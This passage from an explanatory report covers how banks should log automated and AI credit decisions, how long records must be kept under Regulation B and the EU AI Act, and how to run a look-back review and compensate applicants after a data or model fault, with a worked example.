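- the versions of the model and the data preparation, and the threshold and fixed rules in force that day;
- the score, the decision and the reasons it sent to the applicant;
- the name of any reviewer, what that person saw, and whether they overruled the model.

A bank needs to keep more records for a language model, because running the model again can produce a different answer. The bank should save the instructions, the documents the model received and the output. If an agent took several steps, the bank should also log each one.

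Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to keep a consumer's application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months after telling the applicant of the decision. It does not specifically require them to keep a working copy of the model. The EU's AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months, and banks may have to keep them longer under financial law. The six-month minimum would have been just long enough to deal with the Equifax fault, which became public less than five months after it began, but it would be too short for a fault that shows up only in default rates 12 months after the loan.

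### Finding and reversing wrong decisions

Appeals correct only the mistakes that people notice and have the energy to contest, as the Michigan case showed. After discovering a fault, a lender should carry out a look-back review, checking every decision the fault could have affected.

Suppose a vendor sends a bank wrong account ages for three months, and the bank decides 10,000 applications in that time. The bank then reruns all of them with the corrected values.

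| | Corrected decision: approve | Corrected decision: refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Originally approved** | 5,880 | 120 |
| **Originally refused** | 150 | 3,850 |

The fault changed 270 decisions but lowered the approval rate only from 60.3% to 60.0%, so ordinary monitoring would probably have missed it. If one in 20 of the 150 wrongly refused applicants had complained, the bank would have received seven or eight complaints. Without the saved inputs, the bank could not identify the 150 and would have to invite all 4,000 refused applicants to apply again.

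The bank should offer the 150 people a loan without requiring a new application, because another credit inquiry could lower their credit scores. It should leave the 120 loans in place, because those borrowers did nothing wrong, and absorb the losses from any extra defaults the fault caused. Compensation should reflect what each person lost. Someone who borrowed €5,000 elsewhere for a year at 16% instead of 11%, repaying it all at the end, paid €250 more in interest. A family that lost a house because of a refusal lost far more, and the bank's records will not show it, so the bank has to ask applicants what they lost. After a wrong fraud finding, the company also has to withdraw any warning it passed to other firms, or they may keep refusing the same customer.

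A look-back is harder when the fault is in the model rather than its inputs, because there is no corrected version to rerun. Retraining changes some decisions by chance, as the research on equally accurate models showed. A lender can estimate how many by retraining the faulty model several times without fixing it. If that typically reverses 100 refusals and the repaired model reverses 400, the fault probably accounts for about 300 of the 400. The lender cannot tell which 300, so the fairest course is to reconsider all 400.

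There is little published evidence on how often lenders do any of this. The PRA's findings cover inventories, testing and monitoring, but not complaints or compensation. Steptoe advises banks to check whether they can identify affected customers and reconstruct erroneous actions. A bank can test this by choosing a past week at random, supposing that one input was wrong, and timing how long its staff take to list the people whose decisions would change.
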